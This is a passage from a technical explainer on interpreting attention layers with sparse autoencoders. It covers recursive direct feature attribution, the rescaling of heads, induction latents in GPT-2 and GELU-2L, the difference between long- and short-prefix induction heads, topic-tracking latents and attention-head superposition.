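1. Choose a latent of an attention dictionary that is active at some position t, and write its pre-activation as w_i · z_cat.
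2. Split the pre-activation by source position, and choose a position s.
3. Replace the residual stream at s with its reconstruction by another sparse autoencoder, trained on the residual stream, plus an error term. This splits the contribution of s among residual-stream latents.
4. Choose one of these latents and split its own pre-activation among the token embedding, the position embedding, and the outputs of all earlier attention and MLP layers.
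5. Split the output of an earlier attention layer into the latents of that layer's attention dictionary, plus bias and error.
6. Choose one of these latents, treat s as the new destination position, and return to step 1.

For step 3, the contribution of residual-stream latent r through head k is

A^k_ts (w_i,k · W_V^k u_r) g_r / σ_s

where u_r is the latent's decoder vector, g_r its activation, and σ_s the frozen normalization scale. (LayerNorm's remaining operations are linear or add constants, and one can fold them into the value weights and biases.)

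The recursion passes only through attention layers. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to its input, so its output does not split into a sum of contributions from the parts of its input. When a large contribution in step 4 comes from an MLP, the trace stops there.

Kissane and colleagues applied the procedure to the prompt "So Dave is a really good friend isn't" in GPT-2 Small. The most active latent in layer 10 at the end of the prompt was number 14709. Its pre-activation splits by source token as follows.

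| Start marker | So | Dave | is | a | really | good | friend | isn | 't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.27 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.52 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.31 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

The largest contribution, 0.52, comes from "is", and only 0.11 comes directly from "Dave". The researchers split the 0.52 among the residual-stream latents at "is" and picked latent 8758, which contributes 0.06. The three largest contributions to that latent's pre-activation come from the layer 5 MLP (3.14), the layer 2 attention output (2.61) and the layer 3 attention output (2.21). The latents in the layer 2 attention output include the "follows Dave" latent, whose strongest examples include the tokens just after "Dave" in "Dave Grohl" and "Dave Chappelle".

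The researchers conclude that an attention head in layer 2 copies information about "Dave" to the next token, "is", and a head in layer 10 moves it from there to the end of the prompt. Looking only at the layer 10 contribution from "Dave" itself would not reveal this route.

It is less clear how much of the result depends on this route. The ten contributions sum to 0.56, so "is" supplies 93% of the net total but only 55% of the positive contributions. At "is", the error term of the residual-stream dictionary contributes 0.13, more than any single latent and about twice as much as latent 8758. The largest input to latent 8758 comes from an MLP, where the trace has to stop. In layer 2, the attention dictionary's bias accounts for 0.79 of the 2.61. The trace also does not follow a separate route that starts at "friend", which contributes 0.31 at the outset.

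The trace identifies a possible path. Testing that path requires an intervention, such as removing the "follows Dave" latent at "is" and rerunning the later layers.

Decoder weights sometimes do little to narrow down the heads, as the same latent also shows. Its highest scores are 0.18 for head 2.2, 0.17 for head 2.4, 0.14 for head 2.9 and 0.11 for head 2.0. These four heads hold about four fifths of the squared norm, but none scores far above the other three.

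### The activation threshold

The researchers always divide a latent's pre-activation among heads. The pre-activation is linear in the head outputs and equals the activation whenever the latent is active. They explained this after a commenter on an early write-up questioned whether the activation can be divided among heads, since it is the output of a ReLU, which is nonlinear.

The reply settles the objection for a latent that is active on the given input. But removing a head doesn't necessarily lower the activation by that head's contribution. Suppose two heads contribute 3 and −1 and the bias is −1.5, so the activation is 0.5. Removing the first head lowers the pre-activation by 3 but the activation by only 0.5, because the activation can't go below zero. Removing a head with a negative contribution can also switch on a latent that was silent.

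Other activation functions make the problem worse. A JumpReLU latent's activation jumps to zero when its pre-activation falls below the threshold. In a TopK dictionary, whether a latent is active also depends on the pre-activations of the other latents, which are computed from the same heads.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured the effect in residual-stream dictionaries for small Pythia models. In 74% to 89% of cases, zeroing one latent changed which latents the next layer's TopK dictionary selected. In those cases, the latents that entered or left the selection accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations on average. With a ReLU dictionary, at least one latent crossed zero in 69% of cases, but these latents accounted for only 5% of the change because their activations were close to zero when they crossed.

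Li zeroed latents rather than heads, but the thresholds work the same way in both cases. DFA is therefore a safer way to predict an intervention's effect in the 2024 GPT-2 dictionaries, which use ReLU, than it would be in a TopK dictionary.

### Rescaling a head

A more basic problem affects the weight-based score, because the scale of a head's output is partly arbitrary. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, points out that one can multiply a head's value weights and value bias by any positive number c and divide its block of the output projection by c:

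W_V^k → c W_V^k, b_V^k → c b_V^k, W_O^k → W_O^k / c

The two changes cancel, so the head still adds the same vector to the residual stream, and the model's predictions stay the same. But z_k, which lies between the two matrices, is now c times as long.

A latent with slices of norm 0.8 for head 1 and 0.6 for head 2 has scores of 0.57 and 0.43. If we rescale head 2 with c = 10, the latent needs slices in the ratio 0.8 to 6.0 to represent the same content, and the scores become 0.12 and 0.88. Head 2 now has the higher score, although the model computes exactly what it did before.

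DFA does not have this problem if one carries the dictionary over to the rescaled model in this way. The encoder slice for head 2 shrinks to a tenth while the head's output grows tenfold, so the head's share of the pre-activation stays the same. Training a new dictionary on the rescaled model instead can change both measures, because the same relative error in head 2's output now adds 100 times as much to the squared error. Training would therefore favor latents that reconstruct head 2 well.

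According to *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026), any invertible matrix can replace a head's c as long as the output projection undoes it, so the layer's output determines only the product of the value and output matrices. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by working out which sets of weights define the same attention layer. Such a matrix can stretch one direction of a head's output without changing the others. This lengthens the slices of some latents more than others, which can reorder the head's top-scoring latents.

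Rescaling paired weights probably has a modest effect in ordinary models. Kim examined eight public checkpoints and found that factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance the norms of their paired weight matrices. Compression can cause larger changes, since some methods deliberately rescale paired weights before reducing their precision. In grouped-query attention, where several heads share one set of value vectors, the whole group must share one factor, so rescaling does not distort comparisons within the group.

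One can repair the score by measuring each slice after the output projection:

||W_O^k d_i,k|| / Σ_j ||W_O^j d_i,j||

The factors c and 1/c now cancel. The new score also accounts for how much W_O scales each head's slice, which the original score leaves out. If W_O halves the slice of norm 0.8 and doubles the slice of norm 0.6, the latent writes vectors of length 0.4 and 1.2 to the residual stream, and the scores change from 0.57 and 0.43 to 0.25 and 0.75. The new score still doesn't measure whether the heads' vectors reinforce or cancel each other when the layer adds them.

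### Summarizing DFA over many inputs

DFA applies to one input at a time. To get one number per head for a latent, the researchers squared each head's contribution c_k(x), summed over a dataset, and divided by the total for all heads:

V_k = Σ_x c_k(x)² / Σ_x Σ_j c_j(x)²

They called this the fraction of variance explained. On randomly chosen heads of GPT-2 Small, it correlated with the weight-based score, and they expected both to rank latents in roughly the same order. For a few heads, including 8.5, the two agreed less well on the top latents. They used the weight-based score for their survey because it takes less computation, but recommended that anyone reproducing the work use variance explained.

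That advice makes sense, since V_k depends on what the heads output on real text, and the rescaling above leaves it unchanged for a given dictionary. But V_k has its own weaknesses. It squares each head's contribution, so opposite contributions don't cancel. If three heads contribute 5, −5 and 1 on every input, the first two get 49% each and the third gets 2%, although the first two sum to zero. V_k also doesn't subtract the mean, so a head that contributes the same amount to every input can get a large share while explaining none of the variation in the latent's activity.

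One alternative is to divide the covariance between a head's contribution and the latent's pre-activation by the variance of the pre-activation. These shares add up to 1. A constant contribution gets a share of zero, and a head whose contribution tends to fall as the pre-activation rises gets a negative share.

### Later ways of linking directions to heads

The simplest way to avoid the attribution problem is to give each head its own dictionary, so that every latent belongs to one head. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) does this for GPT-2 Small. However, no latent can then represent a feature that several heads write together, which is the limitation that led Kissane and colleagues to concatenate the heads' outputs.

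Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, start from any residual-stream vector that represents a concept, such as the decoder vector of a residual-stream latent. They compute the cosine similarity between this vector and each head's output after W_O on prompts that express the concept, then keep the heads with the highest average similarity across those prompts.

The experiments on Gemma-2-2B-it, which has 208 heads, used latents for "dog", "San Francisco", "yelling" and the French language, with about 100 prompts per latent that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum. For each latent, five heads stood clearly above the rest. Multiplying the output of the five "French" heads by −1 reduced the share of French answers to 3,188 French questions from 85.35% to 1.66%. Steering with the latent itself reduced it to 3.98% at best.

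The intervention is good evidence that the chosen heads matter for answering in French, but weaker evidence about the latent, because reversing a head reverses everything the head does. When Su and colleagues reversed the "San Francisco" heads and asked for five cities in California, the model's list included New York City and London. They suspect the latent covers more than one concept, but heads with several functions would explain the result just as well.

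The comparison happens after W_O, so rescaling a head does not affect it. But cosine similarity ignores length, so a head output of length 0.1 with a similarity of 0.9 outranks one of length 5 with a similarity of 0.5, although the second adds nearly 28 times as much along the concept vector. The ranking also covers every layer. A head in a later layer than the dictionary can score highly because it writes in the same direction, but it cannot have helped activate the latent.

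Another approach measures the part each head plays in a connection between two latents. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use dictionaries trained on the residual stream at every layer. For a source latent with activation a_s and decoder vector v_s, and a target latent one layer later with a_t and v_t, the contribution of head h is

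a_s a_t (v_t^T W_O^h W_V^h v_s) A^h_ts

This is called the head loading of the connection. It resembles the step of recursive DFA that splits a source position's contribution among residual-stream latents, and both hold the attention pattern fixed. The head loading contains the value and output matrices only as a product, so scaling one up and the other down by the same factor leaves it unchanged.

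The main difference is that the target's decoder vector replaces its encoder vector. Kamath and colleagues regard the encoder as only a tool for inferring activations. When latents overlap, however, the decoder vector also picks up contributions from other latents. In the toy layer above, projecting the outputs (4.6, 1.2) onto P's decoder vector gives 3.68 for head 1 and 0.72 for head 2, a total of 4.4, although P has a strength of only 2. The excess of 2.4 comes entirely from Q.

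Kamath and colleagues also considered placing dictionaries on the attention outputs, but found that reconstruction errors built up across layers, so much of the attribution led back to error terms. The trace of the "Dave" prompt shows this problem on a small scale, with an error term of 0.13.

Jermyn and colleagues used the norms of decoder slices as head loadings for dictionaries trained on concatenated value vectors. The rescaling problem applies there too, since value vectors grow by the same factor c as head outputs. They also trained another kind of model, the multitoken transcoder, which learns the loadings during training. Each latent has a fixed set of weights on the layer's attention patterns, and the weighted combination of patterns carries the latent from source positions to destinations. A latent's assignment to heads is therefore part of the model and does not have to be inferred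 afterward. Training a multitoken transcoder takes more compute and needs whole contexts, whereas an autoencoder on attention outputs can learn from one position at a time.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) start from the head instead. In *HeadVis*, a tool for inspecting attention heads, they write one head's output for a pair of positions as a sum of interactions between latents at the attended position and latents at the current one. In a Claude 3.5 Haiku head that attended from the end of one rhyming line to the line break after another, the largest interaction linked a latent for "the current token is a line break" to one for predicting a line break. A decoder slice could show that the head writes the prediction, but not which latent at the source position it read to do so.

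## Induction latents and the division of work among induction heads

Induction is a good test for these tools because researchers already had an account of how two heads perform it. At the second A in "A B … A", the induction head attends to B, so its output should be close to the value vector of B, whichever token A was. A dictionary trained on head outputs should therefore have a latent for each B rather than for each A.

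An induction latent fires on the second A in text of the form "A B … A", for one particular B and any A, and means "B is next by induction". Kissane and colleagues found induction latents in all the models they studied. They knew of none in dictionaries trained on MLP layers, and suspected that this family of latents is unique to attention.

Two other kinds of latent would fire on many of the same inputs. A general induction latent would fire whenever induction predicts the next token, whichever token that is, and a plain prediction latent would fire whenever the model predicts B, for any reason. For B = "board", two simple tests should give different results for the three kinds of latent.

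| Meaning of the latent | Random tokens, then the same tokens again | Text ending in "chalk", no earlier "board" | Text ending in "chalk", earlier "chalkboard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "board" is next by induction | Fires only before the repeated "board" | Silent | Fires |
| Some token is next by induction | Fires throughout the repeat | Silent | Fires |
| "board" is next, for any reason | Fires only before the repeated "board" | Fires | Fires |

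### When the "board" latent fires

The researchers' main example is a "board" latent from the second layer of the two-layer model GELU-2L. If a text mentions a blackboard and the token "black" appears again later, the latent fires on the second "black".

To check this on ordinary text, they wrote a simple program, or "proxy", that flags every token that occurred earlier with "board" right after it, along with some looser matches. High activations occurred almost exclusively on flagged tokens, but low activations also occurred on many unflagged ones. When they weighted each activation by its size, most of the total came from flagged tokens. Across a million tokens, the correlation between activation and flag was only moderate, at 0.50, partly because the flag is either on or off while activations vary in strength.

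Kissane and colleagues give three reasons for the unflagged activations. Some of those in the middle range are loose cases of "board" induction that the program missed. The dictionary may also be too small, so it represents some features as combinations of its latents. And if the model represents features as overlapping directions (the superposition hypothesis), latents will fire weakly on each other's inputs.

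If one head copies the whole vocabulary, the directions it uses for different tokens must overlap somewhat. Suppose a head outputs 64 numbers and represents 50,000 tokens by random directions. Two directions typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.1, positive or negative, but for any one direction, the closest of the other 49,999 has a similarity of about 0.5. A latent that detects "board" would then respond at about half strength to the token with the closest direction, unless the encoder's bias suppresses the response.

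Out of a million tokens, the program also flagged 68 on which the latent did not activate. The researchers read all 68 and concluded that "board" was clearly the wrong prediction there, often because the context pointed more strongly to another token. In one piece of code, for example, an opening bracket and quotation mark come before "board" once, then before "on" in line after line. The researchers' judgment narrows the latent's definition from activating whenever the pattern occurs to activating when induction makes "board" a likely continuation. Calculating a miss rate would also require the number of flagged tokens that did activate the latent.

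The two tests in the table rule out the other kinds of latent. On a sequence of random tokens that was then repeated, the latent fired only where "board" was about to repeat, so it is not a general induction signal. The researchers then wrote prompts that make the model confidently predict "board" without an earlier occurrence, such as "In the classroom, the student ran her fingernails on a chalk". The latent did not fire on these prompts, but it did when they mentioned a chalkboard earlier in the sentence.

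### What the latent does and where it comes from

To see which output tokens a latent promotes, the researchers multiply its decoder vector by the output projection and then by W_U, the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits:

logit effects = W_U W_O d_i

The result is approximate because it ignores the final normalization and the latent's effects through later layers. The largest entry for this latent is "board".

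They also spliced the dictionary into the model, ran the model on 10 million tokens with the latent set to zero wherever it fired, and recorded how much the loss rose. Positions where "board" was the correct next token accounted for 82% of the total increase.

The other 18% of the increase in loss came where the next token wasn't "board", which points to a second effect. If the latent only raised the logit of "board", removing it would slightly improve predictions there. Path patching suggests that the MLP after the attention layer is partly responsible for the second effect. "Board" positions accounted for 84% of the increase in loss when the researchers removed the latent only from the direct path to the logits, and 55% when they removed it only from the MLP's input. The direct path mattered more overall, since the increases through the MLP were rarer and smaller.

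The researchers used DFA to find the latent's origin. Over 10 million tokens, head 1.6 accounts for 94% of the variance in the contributions by head. This head also shows the induction pattern on repeated random text. DFA by source position shows that it copies earlier "board" tokens, which account for most of the variance, and for more than 99.9% when the latent's activation is above 5. Weaker activations have more mixed sources, which is consistent with the proxy's results.

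DFA holds attention fixed, so it can't explain why head 1.6 attended to "board". To investigate this, the researchers used activation patching. They changed an earlier "motherboard" to "chalkboard", so that a later "mother" no longer had a match and the latent stopped firing. They then swapped activations between the two versions, in both directions, and measured the effect on the latent. The output of head 0.2, a previous-token head in the first layer, was necessary for the latent to fire. This fits the two-head account, in which the earlier head records at "board" that "mother" came before it. But the researchers tested only one example and did not work out the full first-layer circuit.

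### Searching for the rest of the family

Once the researchers knew the head, they could search for more induction latents automatically. They selected every latent with a weight-based attribution of at least 0.6 to head 1.6, which gave 586 candidates. For each candidate, they found the output token B that it promotes most and sampled 200 texts containing B. An induction latent should not fire on A the first time the pair "A B" occurs, but should fire on A when the pair occurs again. A candidate passed if it fired in more than 60% of the cases where it should.

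Of the 586 candidates, 450 (77%) passed. In a control group of 500 latents with attributions below 0.1 to head 1.6, only 3 did. The attribution score, computed from weights alone, therefore predicts this behavior well, at least at the two ends of its range.

The researchers call the search a crude proof of concept and expect both false positives and false negatives. Head 1.4 shows a weaker induction pattern, and a latent with equal slices for heads 1.4 and 1.6 scores at most 0.5 for each, so the 0.6 cutoff excludes it from the candidates. Latents scoring between 0.1 and 0.6 are in neither the candidate group nor the control group, so the results don't show how many induction latents the two heads share.

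The researchers also replaced head 1.6's output with its average, and 443 of the 450 latents stopped firing. The search had used decoder vectors, which show where a latent writes, so this result adds evidence that the encoder also relies on head 1.6 to detect these latents.

Kissane and colleagues report that the family makes up 5% of the live latents, a share that corresponds to all 586 candidates. About 24% of the dictionary's 16,384 latents were dead, so the 450 candidates that passed the behavioral test make up about 3.6% of the live ones.

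The model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, three times the number of latents in the dictionary. If every token needs its own induction latent, one layer needs about 50,000 latents for this family alone, and another 50,000 for each other family with one latent per token. The researchers concluded that larger models may need extremely wide dictionaries.

The 450 latents cover less than 1% of the vocabulary. If head 1.6 copies other tokens too, the dictionary must represent those tokens by combining latents or leave them in the error term. Training favors latents for tokens that often repeat, since a latent for a rare token does little to reduce the average loss.

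There may be other ways to divide up induction than one latent per token. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) found induction units by training a replacement for the whole attention layer, made of thousands of small heads that each write along a single direction. For Pythia-160M, each replacement layer has about 6,000 small heads, of which 64 are active at a time.

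One small head performs induction only for "you". It reads from earlier "you" and "your" tokens and raises the logits of several variants of "you". Others perform induction for "ve" or for a whole class of tokens (last names, abbreviations, or Italian text). Another performs induction after "and" or "with", so it depends on the preceding token rather than the predicted one. An automated procedure labeled these heads, so some may be narrower or broader than their labels.

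He et al. found that the "you" unit corresponds about equally to two induction heads in the original model, 5.0 and 5.7. Kissane et al.'s cutoff would probably have excluded this unit.

### Two induction heads in one layer

Induction needs only one previous-token head and one induction head, but models have many more induction heads. According to *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B, or around 30 heads, have an induction score of at least 0.3 on random text, and some score as high as 0.98. GPT-2 Small has two induction heads in layer 5 alone, heads 5.1 and 5.5.

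To find out whether these two heads do the same thing, Kissane and colleagues examined the ten latents with the highest attribution to each. They noticed a difference in the length of the matching prefix, which is the run of tokens ending with the current one that also came just before an earlier copy of the predicted token. In "A B C … A B", the predicted token is C and the matching prefix is "A B", which is two tokens long. The researchers call a prefix long if it has at least two tokens.

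Heads 5.1 and 5.5 each have a latent that activates when induction predicts a hyphen as the next token. To measure the length of the matching prefixes, the researchers compared the text before each strong activation with the text before the source token that contributed most to it. All the top examples for head 5.1's latent had long prefixes, and the strongest one matched four tokens. Most of the top examples for head 5.5's latent matched only one token. Having separate latents for long and short prefixes increases the number of latents a dictionary needs. The layer 5 dictionary has 49,152 latents, slightly fewer than the number of tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary.

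Ten latents per head are thin evidence, so the researchers tested the idea in four ways that don't involve a dictionary.

- They generated random tokens with repeated stretches of different lengths and measured each head's induction score. Head 5.1's score was below 0.3 for one-token prefixes and rose steeply to above 0.7 for long ones. Head 5.5 already scored about 0.7 with one token and rose less.
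- They measured how much each head adds to the logit of the correct next token. Head 5.1's contribution increased sharply for long prefixes, while head 5.5's stayed roughly constant.
- In a random sample of training text, they looked at cases where a head put weight of more than 0.3 on some token other than the start marker. For head 5.1, these were mostly cases of long-prefix induction, and for head 5.5, mostly of one-token induction.
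- They took real passages with long prefixes and replaced one token with a random one, so that only a single token still matched. Head 5.1's average induction score fell from 0.55 to 0.05. Head 5.5 kept a score of 0.43.

The last test is the most convincing because it changes little besides the prefix in a natural passage. The researchers also saw signs of both kinds of head in GPT-2 Medium.

The standard test for induction heads, in which a long random sequence appears twice, doesn't reveal this difference. From the second token of the repeat onward, every position has a matching prefix of at least two tokens, so both kinds of head score well.

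Heads that match several tokens and heads that match only one are both useful. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that tokens such as "the", "San" and "New" often have several successors within one text. If a text says that Ann flew to San Francisco and that Bob lives in San Diego, "San" alone doesn't settle which city comes next, but "flew to San" favors Francisco. A one-token match is more useful when a distinctive token, such as the first piece of an unusual name, reappears in a new context.

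The paper's experiments with Qwen2.5 models also show that such predictions can depend heavily on induction heads. The models had to learn the structure of artificial token sequences from the context. Zeroing all induction heads reduced the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance and made the 3-billion-parameter model perform much worse. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little or no effect.

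### Two types of head, or a matter of degree?

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues had already found long-prefix induction in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), which studied a two-layer attention-only model with two induction heads, 1.5 and 1.6. To test a hypothesis about these heads, they listed the paths through the network that should matter if it were true. They fed every other path into the heads with activations from an unrelated text and measured how much the loss changed on each token. A hypothesis scores 100% if the loss never changes, and 0% if it changes as much as when every path through the two heads carries activations from the unrelated text.

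| Paths that the hypothesis treats as important | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| The basic two-head account | 28.2% |
| Also what the first-layer heads write about the same tokens | 48.6% |
| Also a matching prefix of up to three tokens | 55.2% |
| Also the paths head 1.5 needs to repeat tokens without a match | 73.5% |

Three tokens was the shortest window that performed well. The researchers had noticed that one first-layer head attends almost entirely to the previous token, but others, especially head 0.6, attend to several recent tokens. These heads could supply the longer prefix.

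Kissane and colleagues take this result to mean that both heads in the two-layer model do long-prefix induction, and they contrast it with their own finding that only one of the two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small does. The contrast is weaker than it seems, because Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested heads 1.5 and 1.6 together. The increase from 48.6% to 55.2% shows that the pair uses longer prefixes, but one head could account for the whole increase.

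The last row of the table describes a behavior that the researchers call parroting. Head 1.5 also attends to tokens that are generally likely to recur, with or without a matching prefix, and copies them. Two induction heads can therefore differ in more than the prefix they require.

A survey of a much larger model suggests a continuous range. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 100 passages from four novels, each 2,048 tokens long. For each head, he divided the attention on tokens that follow a match by the head's average attention at the same distance. A value of 1 means no preference. These are the averages over all heads, weighted by their attention, and the values for four individual heads:

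| Head | One-token match | Two-token match | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 1.71 | 3.80 | 4.6 |
| 18.0 | 20.7 | 176.3 | 147.0 |
| 20.6 | 7.0 | 52.3 | 66.7 |
| 19.17 | 4.8 | 11.7 | 12.0 |
| 22.29 | 3.2 | 7.8 | 8.9 |

For 107 heads, the value for a one-token match was at least 3. For longer matches, it grew by a factor of at least 1.5 in 101 of these heads, stayed flat in five and fell in one. Heads that respond to one matching token regardless of the rest are therefore rare in this model. Head 5.5 of GPT-2 Small is not such a head either, since its induction score rises with prefix length.

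The survey has limits as evidence against two types of induction head. Oskin counted only heads that respond clearly to one-token matches, which would exclude a head that needs at least two matching tokens. He also did not remove any heads, so the figures describe where the heads attend but not what the model uses them for.

In natural text, passages that share more words tend to be about the same thing, so a head that matched on meaning would seem to prefer longer prefixes. Oskin found signs of matching on meaning in a group of heads that read from distant text. He compared them with a rule that always picks the earlier occurrence with the longest matching prefix. In about a tenth of the cases where the heads made a prediction, they were right and the rule was wrong. In nearly four fifths of those, the occurrence the heads used shared no preceding token with the current text. For instance,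 they completed "to pay the" with "coach" from the earlier phrase "to tell the coach", which came from the same scene.

A difference of degree can also look like two types when one plots induction scores. Suppose a head gives a match of m tokens the score 3m, and the only other option is the start of the text, where heads often put their attention when nothing matches. If the start has score c, the softmax gives

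attention to the match = e^(3m) / (e^(3m) + e^c)

| Score of the start of the text | One-token match | Two-token match |
|---|---|---|
| c = 4 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| c = 2 | 0.73 | 0.98 |

The first row resembles head 5.1, which goes from below 0.3 to above 0.7. The second resembles head 5.5, which starts at about 0.7. The two toy heads compare prefixes in the same way and differ only in how strongly the start of the text competes with a match. GPT-2's heads may not work like this, but a single mechanism could produce both heads' scores.

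*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) describes a related construction with two attention layers. The first layer copies information from one and two tokens back, and the second compares it with the current context. Multiplying the second layer's scores by a large fixed number concentrates its attention on exact matches, while keeping the other weights identical but letting the multiplier adapt to the position in the text spreads attention over full and partial matches.

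Besides prefix length, induction heads also divide their work by what they copy. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words or concepts. The word-level heads attend to the ends of multi-token words and are responsible for tasks such as translating a word. When the researchers ablated the token-level heads, models paraphrased passages they would otherwise have copied word for word.

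*Selective Induction Heads* (2025) describes circuits that accumulate evidence over the context to choose which earlier position to copy from. The models were trained on artificial sequences in which the next token depends on the token a certain number of steps back. That number varies between sequences, so a fixed prefix-matching rule would not solve the task.

The number of induction heads also depends on how much copying a model has to do through attention. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary models of 1.7 billion parameters with models that have an extra copying component. On random sequences of 128 tokens that then repeat, the ordinary models have 13 to 15 heads with induction scores above 0.3. The models with the copying component have 4 and copy more accurately. Repeated random text gives every position after the first a long prefix, so we can't tell from these counts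 whether the copying component replaces mainly long-prefix heads, short-prefix heads or both.

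## Context-tracking latents, and latents written by several heads

An induction latent fires at one position, just before the token it predicts. Other latents stay active over a stretch of text and track its topic or the kind of sentence. Kissane and colleagues found two families of these latents in all the models they studied. Long-range context latents, which they call high-level context features, are active through most of a text on a topic and have no clear stopping point. Local context latents are active for a shorter stretch, often a single sentence, and stop at a marker such as a question mark or a closing parenthesis.

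The researchers drew this distinction by reading examples and did not measure a boundary between the two families. They studied one latent from each family in detail, both from the second layer of GELU-2L, where they also found the "board" latent. Because the training sequences were short, "long-range" here means at most 127 tokens back.

### A text about pets

The long-range example is a latent that fires in texts about pets. To test this description, the researchers listed pet words by hand ("dog", "pet", "canine" and so on) and flagged every token that comes after one of them. High activations fell almost entirely on flagged tokens. The test is lenient, though, because any activation after the first pet word counts as correct, so it can't show whether the latent switches off when the topic changes.

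The latent directly raises the logits of pet words. It also gets its input from pet words, according to DFA by source position, which splits the latent's pre-activation among earlier tokens. Pet words account for most of the variance in the contributions, and for more than 90% where the activation is above 2. Head 1.1 attends heavily to them.

The researchers concluded that a single head can easily produce this kind of latent, because it only has to attend to earlier words on the topic and copy what they have in common. A toy calculation shows how the signal would behave. Suppose a head gives every pet word a score of 4 and every other token a score of 0. If n of the N tokens so far are pet words, the softmax gives them a combined attention of

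n e⁴ / (n e⁴ + N − n)

In a text of 100 tokens, one pet word gets 36% of the attention, five together get 74%, and ten get 86%. The signal therefore rises quickly with the first few pet words and then levels off. It also fades if no more pet words follow. A single pet word's share falls from 74% in a text of 20 tokens to 36% in a text of 100. This gradual fading would explain why such latents have no clear stopping point.

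He and colleagues later found similar units in a much larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, with the method that had produced the "you" induction unit. Some of their small heads attend to a topic's keywords from all the tokens that follow. One responds to words about the presidency, and others to alcohol addiction, dynamical systems, medication instructions and terms of service. The researchers call these heads thematic anchors and hypothesize that they steer later predictions toward the topic's vocabulary. The researchers found them by manual inspection and do not say how common they are.

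### A question starting with "Which"

The local example fires in questions that start with "Which". The researchers' proxy flagged up to ten tokens after each "Which", stopping early at punctuation. Again, most high activations fell on flagged tokens, but many low ones did not. All the unflagged activations in the middle of the range came from questions with a lowercase "which", so those mismatches were errors in the proxy, not in the description of the latent.

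The latent's main direct effect is to raise the logits of question marks, which helps the model close the question. Its input comes from the word "Which". Across 10 million tokens, "Which" accounts for more than half of the variance in the contributions by source token, and for over 95% when the latent's activation is above 2.

Three heads each account for more than 10% of this latent's variance, whereas a single head accounts for 94% of the "board" latent's. When analyzed separately, each of the three heads mainly copies information from "Which".

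They also traced the signal further back. They altered a prompt so that the latent no longer fired, then swapped activations between the two versions. The first layer's MLP output mattered much more than its attention output, and the most important position was "Which". In a separate dictionary trained on the MLP's outputs, one latent stood out at that position, and it appears to respond simply to the token "Which". The heads therefore seem to copy a signal for the word itself.

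Corrupting the MLP's output at the later word "look" changed the latent by 20%, but restoring that output in the altered prompt had no effect on the latent. The researchers could not explain this discrepancy.

### Attention-head superposition

If three heads each do part of the same job, the head may be the wrong unit for describing the layer. Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan had proposed the hypothesis of attention-head superposition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a set of informal research notes. It holds that, by analogy with superposition in neurons, an attention layer might perform more jobs than it has heads by spreading each job over several heads.

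To test this, the researchers trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain three-token patterns appeared more often than chance. The patterns shared a source token but needed different predictions, as in "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". A single head can't handle such patterns together without errors. When the data had more of these patterns than the model had heads, the trained models spread each pattern over at least two heads. The researchers warned that studying a head in isolation could therefore be misleading.

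Two heads can handle three patterns. For example, if the third pattern is "keep … under control", head 1 could add 1 to the logit of "mind" and 0.8 to that of "control" when it attends fully to "keep". Head 2 could likewise add 1 to the logit of "bay" and 0.8 to that of "control".

| Current token | Head 1's attention to "keep" | Head 2's attention to "keep" | "mind" | "bay" | "control" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
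| in | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| at | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| under | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |

The correct word has the highest logit in every row, although neither head alone is responsible for "control". Someone who examined only head 1 would conclude that it promotes "mind" and "control", but wouldn't see why it promotes "control".

The same trick works for any number of patterns. Give pattern i an angle θ_i between 0 and 90 degrees. At its current token, let the two heads attend to "keep" with weights cos θ_i and sin θ_i. Let full attention from the two heads add cos θ_j and sin θ_j to the logit of pattern j's next token. That token's logit is then

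cos θ_i cos θ_j + sin θ_i sin θ_j = cos(θ_i − θ_j)

This is largest when j = i. With five evenly spaced patterns, the correct token gets 1 and the next highest gets 0.92. Larger value vectors would widen the gap.

Jermyn, Olah and Henighan later found flaws in their toy model. A commenter on *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a post that proposes a different model, calls this a cautionary tale. The commenter argues that when a model's algorithm doesn't line up with its heads, the researchers may have misunderstood the algorithm, so the mismatch doesn't show that the model has packed in more circuits than it has room for. The commenter suspects that the researchers went wrong by treating a one-layer model as a set of three-token patterns.

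Comparing the number of patterns with the number of heads does not measure how much a layer can do. In the "keep" example, the two heads rank the right word first every time, so three patterns are not too many for them. Ordinary superposition, by contrast, causes interference between overlapping directions.

The hypothesis remained open even though its first demonstration did not hold up. *Gated Attention Blocks*, which reports early attempts to remove this kind of superposition, still calls it merely "conceivable". According to He and colleagues, a later toy model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) put five known attention functions in superposition over two heads. A constructed example like this can show that superposition is possible, but not that language models trained on ordinary text use it.

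### Three ways for heads to share a latent

Kissane and colleagues found the notion of attention-head superposition confusing and poorly defined. It is confusing partly because heads can share a latent in at least three ways.

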